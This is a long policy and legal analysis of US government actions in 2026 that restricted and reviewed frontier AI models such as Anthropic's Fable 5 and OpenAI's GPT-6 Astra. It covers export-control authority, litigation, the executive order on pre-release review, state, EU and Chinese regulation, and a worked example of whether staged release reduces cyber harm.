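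A ban on every foreign person is much harder to justify under that rule. The rule lets Commerce require a licence for "specific exports", and an order covering all foreigners in all countries is far from specific. The order shut out Britain's AI Security Institute while the institute was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

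Commerce's best defence is that spies lie about who they are. Anthropic couldn't tell a Canadian programmer from a Chinese officer pretending to be one, so an order limited to the named countries would have been easy to evade. This would justify quite a broad order, at least for a short time. But a spy can also pretend to be an American or steal an American's account, and the letter left Americans free to use both models. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, whose identities the company knew.

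### Is using a hosted model an export?

Both grounds also require an item and an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the model's weights, its answers and access to it separately, which is the most useful way to approach this requirement.

The weights are the easiest case because they are information a company needs to run the model, which fits the definition of technology fairly well. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on them would mostly have affected foreign employees at Anthropic who work with them directly, possibly including people the company needed to fix the jailbreak.

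Some of a model's answers could also count as technology. The regulations already control information needed to develop "intrusion software", with exceptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. If a model gave a foreign user instructions for building such software, its answer might be an export. But most answers don't count as technology, and Lutnick's letter named the models, not their answers. Rozenshtein argues that to justify cutting off all access for fear of a few dangerous answers, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't stop them. The legal question then depends on how serious the jailbreak was, which the two sides disagreed about.

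That leaves access, which is what the letter actually restricted. Commerce had addressed remote access in three advisory opinions, which are written answers to companies asking how the rules apply to them:

- **2009:** A company that rents out computing power over the internet isn't exporting, because it ships nothing to the user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) added that the company need not ask about its customers' nationality.
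- **2011:** A cloud provider doesn't need deemed-export licences for foreign technical staff who can reach customers' controlled data, according to the summary in Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).
- **2014:** When foreign customers use software on an American server without downloading it, "there is no export of software", as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) puts it.

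All three were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. The 2009 opinion may help explain why the shutdown was global. Commerce had told the industry it didn't need to check nationality, then issued an order that Anthropic could obey without shutting down for everyone only if it had such a check ready.

The opinions don't settle the matter, though. Latham & Watkins notes that they depend on particular facts and were not meant as a complete set of rules. The 2014 opinion also acknowledges that "there may be export of technology in this context". The customers in 2009 brought their own programs and data, whereas a frontier model supplies expertise that the customer may not have. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) makes the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of capability,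 with both civilian and military uses, that they exist to govern.

This is a good argument for giving Commerce the power, but a weaker argument that Commerce already has it. A deemed export requires a "release", and under a rule the bureau adopted in 2016, merely having potential access to technology isn't a release. Commerce might argue that foreign rivals can extract some of what is in the weights by training their own models on Fable 5's answers, which is called distillation. A good reply, made in the Harvard Law Review, is that the regulations exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can work backwards from it to something like the source code. If slow and imperfect reconstruction doesn't count there, it is hard to see why distillation should.

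Commerce had another tool that doesn't depend on an export. The 2009 opinion warned that Americans may need a licence for services that they know will help build missiles or chemical and biological weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) extended such restrictions to activities that support certain foreign military-intelligence users. Commerce could plausibly have used this rule to forbid Anthropic from serving the GRU or its Chinese counterpart. That order would have been much narrower and would have left Fable 5 online.

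Sanctions are another possible legal basis, because the Treasury already uses them to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But Harvard Law Review finds sanctions law an even weaker basis for the June order. The exemption for informational materials applies directly to sanctions, and the Treasury has no close equivalent of an is-informed letter.

### What Congress thought the law covered

The House of Representatives evidently believed that Commerce lacked power over remote access. In January 2026 it voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over the internet. The bill's sponsor told colleagues that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Office of Rep. Mike Lawler, *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House*, 2026). The bill was still pending in the Senate in late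 June, when FDD Action urged its passage in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

Critics of the Anthropic order rely heavily on this bill, perhaps too heavily. Courts give only modest weight to a later Congress's view of what an earlier law meant, and Congress sometimes passes bills just to remove doubt. The sponsors were also addressing a different problem, Chinese companies renting American AI chips that they can't legally buy. Even if it became law, the bill would apply only to items that the export regulations already cover, so Commerce would still have to show that a hosted model, as opposed to its weights, is such an item.

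The Biden administration had tried a more conventional way of controlling models with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the public control list. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and stopped enforcing it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*, the entry for model weights still exists but is not enforced.

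| | AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | Letter to Anthropic (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| What needed a licence | Transferring the weights, with exceptions for close allies | Any foreign national's access |
| Who had to comply | Every developer with such a model | Anthropic |
| Form | Published regulation | Private letter |
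| Outcome | Commerce stopped enforcing it in May 2025 | Commerce withdrew it after 18 days |

The Diffusion Rule had many critics, but a developer could at least read it and work out whether it applied. It also focused on protecting model weights, which fits the structure of export law much better. Neither approach restricted published weights. The rule exempted them, and the regulations exclude widely disseminated software in general. Export law therefore has the least control over models with published weights, which are also the hardest to recall.

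### The lawsuit that ended before a ruling

Anthropic never challenged the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had developers in Canada who lost access to Fable 5 overnight. It sued on June 23 in the federal court in Washington, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The complaint argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows and violated emergency-powers and administrative law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion asked the judge to throw out the order and to suspend it in the meantime.

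A week later Commerce lifted the controls. Legion then dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

Legion might have lost even if its reading of the regulations was better. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge a federal agency. Legion would probably have had to show that Commerce acted entirely outside its powers or violated the Constitution. Judges will hear such claims, but they are harder to win, especially when the government invokes national security.

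Commerce therefore still claims the power and can use it again. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) observes that the June 30 letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm sued over the order and so has an interest in saying this, but the point is fair. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) concludes that negotiating may work better than suing, since Anthropic got its models back in under three weeks. If every developer takes that advice, no judge will decide whether the order was lawful.

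### When a request becomes unlawful pressure

Officials can ask a company for something without a statute, and they may argue for it as hard as they like. The Supreme Court most recently set the limit on such requests in a case about insurance. Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had urged insurers to stop doing business with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she also offered one insurer leniency over unrelated violations if it agreed.

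In *National Rifle Association of America v. Maria T. Vullo*, Sotomayor (2024) wrote for a unanimous Court that officials may not coerce private parties in order to punish or suppress views they dislike. The threat need not be explicit. The John Locke Foundation's account of the ruling stresses that a promise to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute. Courts consider an official's tone, whether she has power over the listener, whether she mentioned consequences, and whether the listener felt threatened.

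Some of these factors fit the request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6. Lutnick had power over the company and had just used it against a competitor, but no one has reported a threat. Kessler was blunter in July, when he told the House that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary review in the June 2 executive order. An official may warn people that he will enforce the law, but Kessler's remark is harder to defend if the law doesn't give the bureau that power.

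*Vullo* protects speech, however. A developer would have to persuade a court that officials asked for a delay in order to suppress expression, and officials would reply that they wanted to prevent hacking. There is no equally well-developed rule against pressuring a company to postpone a product.

Customers would face another obstacle in *Murthy v. Missouri*, which the Supreme Court decided a few weeks after *Vullo*. Two states and several social media users sued, claiming that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts, so the users could not show that officials had caused the harm or were likely to cause more.

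The same would probably happen to a company left out of the GPT-5.6 preview. OpenAI gave its own reasons for a phased launch, so the excluded company would struggle to prove that it would have had the model sooner without the White House's involvement. OpenAI could prove this much more easily, but a developer that has decided to cooperate is unlikely to sue. Informal requests are therefore hard to challenge in court, even when they work like orders.

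### Free-speech claims a developer could make

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights has a respectable First Amendment argument. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The case concerned export controls on encryption software, and a licence requirement for publishing weights would be rather similar. But programmers read source code to learn from each other, and nobody can read a model's few hundred billion weights that way. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. The government would argue that restricting a model that writes exploits also targets what the model does.

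For a hosted model, the developer would have to argue that the model's answers are speech, either the developer's own or information that users have a right to receive. The law on this is unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Even if courts eventually protect such output, they often allow restrictions that target dangerous conduct and aren't much broader than necessary. An order that stopped all foreigners from using Fable 5 for anything, including writing poems, would be vulnerable to a challenge that it was too broad.

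A retaliation claim avoids these difficulties because it concerns the company's own criticism of the government. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted such a claim about part of the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, on a government record that the judge called "slim". The claim would have been harder to win against the June 12 order, because Anthropic would have needed to prove that officials acted because of its views, and they could point to a jailbreak report from Amazon.

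### What Congress is considering

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the agenda. Bills that the outgoing Congress hasn't passed, including the Remote Access Security Act, will lapse when its term ends, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. President Trump could veto any bill the new Congress passes.

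The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and set up a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) objects that the precursor traits describe models people already use. Unlike a licensing law, the Act would not let a developer show that its model is safe enough. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the new Congress.

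The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closer to requiring approval before release. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy an advanced model without taking part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would guarantee officials the evidence they lacked in June, but taking part doesn't mean passing, and the bill on its own wouldn't define when officials may block a release.

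Some in the industry want Congress to go further. Days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei wrote that the government should have "the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism. Such a law would settle most of the legal questions the June order raised. It would also have to define "unacceptable", which nobody did in the dispute over Fable 5.

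### State laws

Three states have passed laws about frontier developers, and none lets officials block a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and issue a report when they release a new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days and may not punish employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

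Illinois goes furthest in checking whether companies keep their commitments. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). However, auditors can't stop a launch even if they find a problem.

In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. These laws give state officials some leverage, because a company that publishes a framework and then ignores it can face a fine, but the company still largely decides what goes into the framework.

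### The European Union and China

European Union law explicitly grants the power that the US government was improvising. Since August 2, 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to require a developer to restrict the availability of a general-purpose model on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can first demand access to the model to evaluate it, and may open a dialogue with the developer before requiring anything. The Act calls these demands "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need approval before launch, so the Commission would normally be acting on a model that Europeans already use.

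In China, measures in force since August 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. The process is formally a filing, but it works much like a licence because a company can't lawfully launch without completing it. The tests focus heavily on whether the model produces politically forbidden content. The measures don't cover models that a company uses internally and doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so a developer could build a very capable hacking model for its own use without registering it.

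## How does US review before release work, and who decides?

US review of frontier models before release rests on an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, a framework that officials finished in August but had not published by mid-October, and agreements between developers and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The United States has no equivalent of China's filing system or the European Commission's power to recall a model. Officials call the process voluntary, and on paper it is, but a leading developer that stays out runs a risk it can't easily measure.

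The oldest part of the US system is a set of agreements that let CAISI test models before deployment. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from 2024. In May 2026 CAISI renegotiated them and announced similar ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The June order added a second layer of review and gave the leading role to other agencies.

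### The executive order of June 2

The order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), mostly concerns the government's own defences. It directs agencies to secure their networks, hire more security specialists and prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. Section 3, on frontier models, gave officials 60 days to build two things.

One is a classified benchmarking process that tests how well models can hack. Officials use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA share responsibility for it, and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department. The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might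 learn that its model is covered without learning why. The order doesn't mention CAISI, and Commerce takes part through the head of CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

The other is the voluntary framework, under which a developer can do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
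3. Work with the government to choose trusted partners, who get the model early.

The 30 days run before the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", not before public release, as press accounts usually describe. The partners then get their own head start, and the order sets no limit on it, so a developer that followed every step could wait well over a month before selling to the public. The government gets access for at most 30 days, but the order doesn't require anyone to reach a conclusion by the end or specify what should happen if the testers find something alarming.

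The best-known clause provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, which is narrower than the general bar on mandatory licensing that Axios and many critics of the administration took it to be. Another clause preserves whatever powers agencies already have, so the Commerce Department could issue its export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days later without breaching the text. A further clause prevents anyone from suing to enforce the order that contains these clauses, so a developer couldn't enforce the disclaimer in court.

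Section 2 also created a clearinghouse for software flaws. When dozens of organisations use similar models to search the same program, they will find many of the same flaws, and the program's maintainers may get more duplicate reports than they can handle. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the searching, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which patches should come first. Companies take part voluntarily. The Treasury leads it, with the NSA and CISA. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) found the choice of the Treasury puzzling and suspected it had to do with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's large role in the response to Mythos. The administration launched the clearinghouse in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle, about two weeks after the order's deadline.

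### The draft that Trump dropped

Trump had nearly signed the same order twelve days earlier. On May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony in the Oval Office the next afternoon. It canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

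David Sacks, who had by then left his job as White House AI czar, had phoned the president that morning. One official said he did so "unbeknownst to anybody" and derailed the order. Sacks reportedly told Trump that some in the industry worried voluntary review could become licensing in practice and slow American developers down. Another source explained the outcome by saying that Trump "just hates regulation".

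*White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) called the order signed in June nearly identical to the draft that Politico had published on May 22. The draft already contained the disclaimer about licensing. The important difference was that the government's early access fell from 90 days to 30. That was a real concession, since 90 days is a long time in this industry. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers had recently released six models within three months, and CAISI might have struggled to review that many at once.

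The White House was divided. Bessent's side took the danger seriously and wanted the order. Outside the White House, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for mandatory testing, which went well beyond anything in the draft.

Frazier and Rozenshtein, both law scholars, thought the draft order was about as mild as a serious response could be. They objected more to how it was dropped. In their view, the administration had no reliable process for settling disagreements about frontier AI, so policy depended on whom the president had spoken to last. They also argued that the government would still be involved in release decisions without the order, but officials would get access to models through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. If a serious attack came, they thought a White House with no plan would probably overreact.

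Events in June supported their view, though not quite as they expected. Trump did sign the order, but officials hadn't yet built the framework when Amazon's chief executive told Bessent about the jailbreak of Fable 5. A day later the model was offline. Any government will reasonably use the phone in an emergency, but the problem in June was that officials had no agreed procedure for checking what they were told.

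### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework on August 1, the day it was due, and presented it at the White House on August 4 to staff from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Companies had seen an earlier draft and sent back changes. Nobody at the meeting could scan or photograph the final text, so even the firms that took part are working largely from memory, Axios reported. The White House didn't plan to publish the framework, and the June order doesn't require publication, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

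People who attended the briefings described its main terms to reporters:

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk".
- It leaves out open models, and a clause rules out using it to restrict open models that are already public.
- Companies should submit models that are close to launch, not early versions.
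- During the review, the models stay in high-security storage, with detailed logs of who uses them.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review together.
- It has no procedure for telling the public about incidents that a model causes before its release, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

This definition is looser than the order's, which covers a model if its hacking ability passes a measured threshold. Under the framework as described, a developer has to guess whether its model is covered. One source told Axios that the definition amounted to telling companies "you know what I mean". That may work for OpenAI and Anthropic, which know when they have built something new, but it is not much use to a company just behind them.

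It is unclear whose employees the framework would restrict. Axios wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean the developer's own employees. If so, the framework would cover internal use, which release rules usually miss, and a company would lose the use of its best model for a month. But the order lists protections against insider risk among the conditions on the government's access, which suggests that the limit may apply to government employees instead.

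Leaving out open models is odd on safety grounds, because nobody can recall published weights. The practical case for it is that the open models that worry Washington most come from China. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese model families. That doesn't explain why officials also exempted American open models. Nolan found that American developers of open models weren't sure whether to be pleased. They face fewer hurdles, but customers may come to prefer closed models that look government-approved. Officials told the companies on August 4 that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

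People who agree on little else objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, told Nolan the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. In September more than 25 organisations from left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy helps the biggest developers, because smaller and open-source companies mostly took no part in the discussions (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

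There is a decent case for keeping the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the tests could train a model to score just under the threshold, and foreign intelligence services would learn which abilities American agencies fear. These reasons don't apply to the procedure, since a company doesn't need to see the test questions to know whom to contact, how long officials have and on what grounds they may object. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the text was still not public on October 13 and outsiders still couldn't tell which models it covered or whether it restricted sharing with foreign governments.

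### Choosing the trusted partners

Until the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI drew up their own lists of early users, though officials sometimes objected. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the newest models. One source said that under the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, the White House would decide which companies got access, and future rollouts would need explicit government approval of the partners. That left the future of company programmes such as Project Glasswing in doubt.

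A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases and that companies decide their timing and scope. A week earlier, an official had denied that GPT-5.6 had received approval, saying "No such permission is required or granted."

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can decide when to launch a model while officials decide who may have it first. But the scope of a limited release depends largely on who gets access, so if CNBC's sources are right, the official's statement was misleading about that stage. Sam Altman's June memo to OpenAI staff, which described approval "customer by customer", makes the sources easier to believe. The June order would allow either arrangement, because it has developers and officials "collaborate" on choosing the recipients. It gives the clearinghouse no role in that choice.

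A bank on the list can find security flaws in its own software before criminals get a similar model, while a rival without early access has to wait. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership one of the hottest tickets in corporate America and described widespread confusion about the programme. The June order gives some idea of who should benefit, since it directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. In August, it was unclear whether allied governments could qualify.

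A secret list is also easy to abuse. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes a hypothetical in which a president gives his own party's national committee a new model before an election and leaves the other party's off the list. Publishing the list would be an easy safeguard, although some members might reasonably object to revealing which software they were repairing.

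### GPT-6 Astra as a worked example

Astra came up for review just as the framework took effect. On August 7, three days after the White House meeting, OpenAI announced that the model might reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking. It promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing. In an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra. He said the review was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it," and called it a "productive process."

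OpenAI launched the model on September 3. If the government's review began after the August announcement, it lasted at most 27 days, within the 30 days the order allows. In his remarks, Altman didn't say which agencies took part or which version they received. Under the framework as described, the government asks for a version close to launch.

Outside testers' work is better documented. The security company Irregular tested Astra's hacking, and Britain's AISI also examined the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the launch, adds that a nonprofit called SecureBio tested the model's knowledge of biology. SecureBio received two versions with safeguards and others without, including one that OpenAI had trained not to refuse biological requests. A reviewer needs the unprotected versions to measure the model's full ability and the protected ones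 to check whether the safeguards hold. Astra got the highest score SecureBio had seen on a test of virology knowledge, 57.8%. The June order requires benchmarks only for hacking, so it would not by itself oblige officials to test a model's knowledge of biology.

| What OpenAI held back | For how long | Whose choice |
|---|---|---|
| Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Until it complied | OpenAI |
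| A large training run for later versions | Until August 28 | OpenAI |
| The release | Until September 3 for selected organisations, and some days more for paying customers | OpenAI |
| The most advanced hacking functions | Still limited to a small group at launch | OpenAI, possibly with officials' approval of the group |

OpenAI attributed these delays to its own Preparedness Framework and the security work that followed the Hugging Face break-in. In June, by contrast, White House offices had asked it to limit GPT-5.6. The last entry in the table is uncertain. OpenAI told reporters that the small group consisted of people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, including the US government, but declined to name them, according to Fortune (2026). If CNBC's July report was accurate, officials may have had a say in who else was in it.

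The government was thus both a reviewer of Astra and one of its first users. Officials had a similar double role in April, when they opposed the expansion of Mythos partly to protect their own access. An agency that depends on a model for defence has reason to want early access and to want others to wait, and these motives have little to do with whether the public release is safe.

The partners' head start was also surprisingly short. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised Astra to paying ChatGPT users and developers "in the coming days". GPT-5.6, a weaker model that OpenAI had placed below Critical, spent 13 days in limited preview. Astra's wait was probably shorter partly because OpenAI had better safeguards and held back the most dangerous functions. Officials had also had the summer to set up a process, after asking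 OpenAI in June to wait while they built one.

Companies and officials had already made promises that covered the next models. In September an official defended asking British testers to wait by saying that US review came first for every new frontier model. That would include GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. The company's June settlement required it to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* of November 11 reports that Fable 5.2 set a record on an index that combines many benchmarks, so it very likely qualifies. AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for four days before its launch that month. By then the White House had withdrawn its request that British testers wait, so we can't infer from AISI's access whether American agencies had reviewed the model first.

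### Who does the testing

CAISI tested GPT-5.6 in June and July, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. CAISI is very small for this job, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has also been acting director since then. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

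By October it also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). More importantly, its supervision was changing. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

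CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary serves at the president's pleasure and signed the order against Anthropic, so it never had the independence of a court or a central bank. Still, the people who measured a model were somewhat separate from the people who decided what to do about it. Kratsios's and Cairncross's offices asked to limit GPT-5.6, and Cairncross's office made the request about British testers. If CAISI's testers report to these two men, the officials who want a restriction will also supervise the staff who judge whether the evidence supports it.

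The Fable 5 dispute shows why that distance was useful. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong, and they may well have thought so while their own department was keeping the model offline. A tester who works for the White House would find it harder to hold that view, and harder still to let a company publish it. Critics quoted by the Associated Press mostly worry about the opposite pressure, that officials will soften bad findings to please the industry. Both are possible, and outsiders would struggle to detect either because the centre no longer publishes its reports.

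Some people think that being close to the president might get the centre more attention and more money, which it badly needs. The move might also end the confusion of June, when companies couldn't tell which agency was in charge. A White House official cited coordination problems when explaining the transfer. These are good reasons to bring the centre's work closer to decision-makers, but not to stop publishing it. The US agency that crash-tests cars also answers to the executive branch, and it publishes its results.

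Under the June order, the NSA's director decides what counts as a covered model, regardless of who runs CAISSI. The NSA has far more hacking expertise than a $10 million testing centre could hire. But it also breaks into foreign networks, and a month of exclusive access to a model that finds zero-days is useful for that as well as for defence. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants to give the job to a civilian agency, where AI governance "can be seen and questioned".

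### How voluntary is the process?

On paper, the process is entirely voluntary. The order sets no penalty for developers that decline, and it disclaims any licensing power. Companies also have their own reasons to take part. They get free testing from people with access to classified intelligence, and if something later goes wrong, they can point out that the government saw the model first. Altman told Axios that close work with the American and British institutes would matter more as models improve, which suggests he doesn't see it as a burden. The best evidence that the process is voluntary is Astra, a model OpenAI could have sold sooner but delayed for its own reasons. The government's review fitted within that delay.

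The Center for American Progress argues, to the contrary, that the steps add up to a licensing system, even though no single step created one. Officials decide which models count, see them first, help choose the early users and, for GPT-5.6, gave what a source called a green light for the public launch. Above all, the Commerce Department had shown in June what it could do to a company that resisted, and in July the head of its export bureau reminded companies of that power. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces".

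The Center overstates its case when it says the president has assumed control over the release of powerful models. Nobody has shown that officials delayed Astra, and companies with less advanced systems appear to fall outside the framework. But the Center is right about the threat. A process is voluntary only if a company can decline and carry on as before, and after June 12 no leading developer had good reason to believe it could. The pressure also isn't equal across developers. OpenAI was on good terms with the administration and could probably have refused a minor request without much trouble. Anthropic was in court against the Pentagon, and Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the export controls it had faced.

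An ordinary licensing law would give developers published criteria, a deadline and someone to appeal to. The American process gives them none of these, though it also spares them the fees, paperwork and automatic delays that licensing usually brings. Sacks warned in May that voluntary review would turn into licensing. He had a point, but his call helped delay the order by twelve days, and officials then had to implement it during a crisis. The Center wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule him.

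## Does holding back a model reduce harm?

Companies and officials who hold back a model that is good at hacking usually want to give defenders a head start. Trusted partners use the model to find and fix flaws while attackers have only weaker tools. This helps if the partners can fix enough flaws before attackers get an equally capable model. But a restricted release also keeps the model from every defender who isn't a partner, so a badly judged delay can slow fixes without slowing attacks much.

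### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in the world's software. After a general release, defenders fix 20% of the remaining flaws each week and attackers exploit 1% of them. Attackers therefore exploit 10 flaws in the first week, 8 in the second, 6.4 in the third and so on, or about 50 in all.

Now suppose that only trusted partners get the model for the first four weeks. With fewer people at work, they fix 10% a week. About 656 flaws remain when everyone gets the model, and attackers exploit about 33 of them after that. The total then depends on what attackers can do during the four weeks with their other tools:

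| Release | Exploited during the restriction | Exploited afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release at once | – | 50 | 50 |
| Four-week restriction, attackers at 0.2% a week | 7 | 33 | 40 |
| Four-week restriction, attackers at 0.5% a week | 17 | 33 | 50 |
| Four-week restriction, attackers at 1% a week | 34 | 33 | 67 |

The delay helps if attackers' rate during it is 0.2% a week. It does harm if the rate is 1%, because attackers then already have an equal tool and the delay only slows defenders. The break-even rate is 0.5%, half the attackers' rate after release, because the partners fix flaws half as fast as defenders as a whole. In general, a restriction helps if it slows attackers by a larger factor than it slows defenders. As long as these rates stay constant, a longer delay makes the effect larger but doesn't change whether it helps or harms.

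In practice, the rates change when a rival releases something similar. If attackers start at 0.2% and get an equally capable tool after two weeks, the four-week restriction ends with about 52 exploited flaws, slightly more than with no restriction. Ending the restriction after two weeks would have kept the total to about 44. The right length for a delay therefore depends on both the partners' progress and other companies' releases.

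The example treats all flaws as equally serious and assumes that nobody writes new ones. It also assumes that a flaw is harmless once somebody has fixed it, which is wrong.

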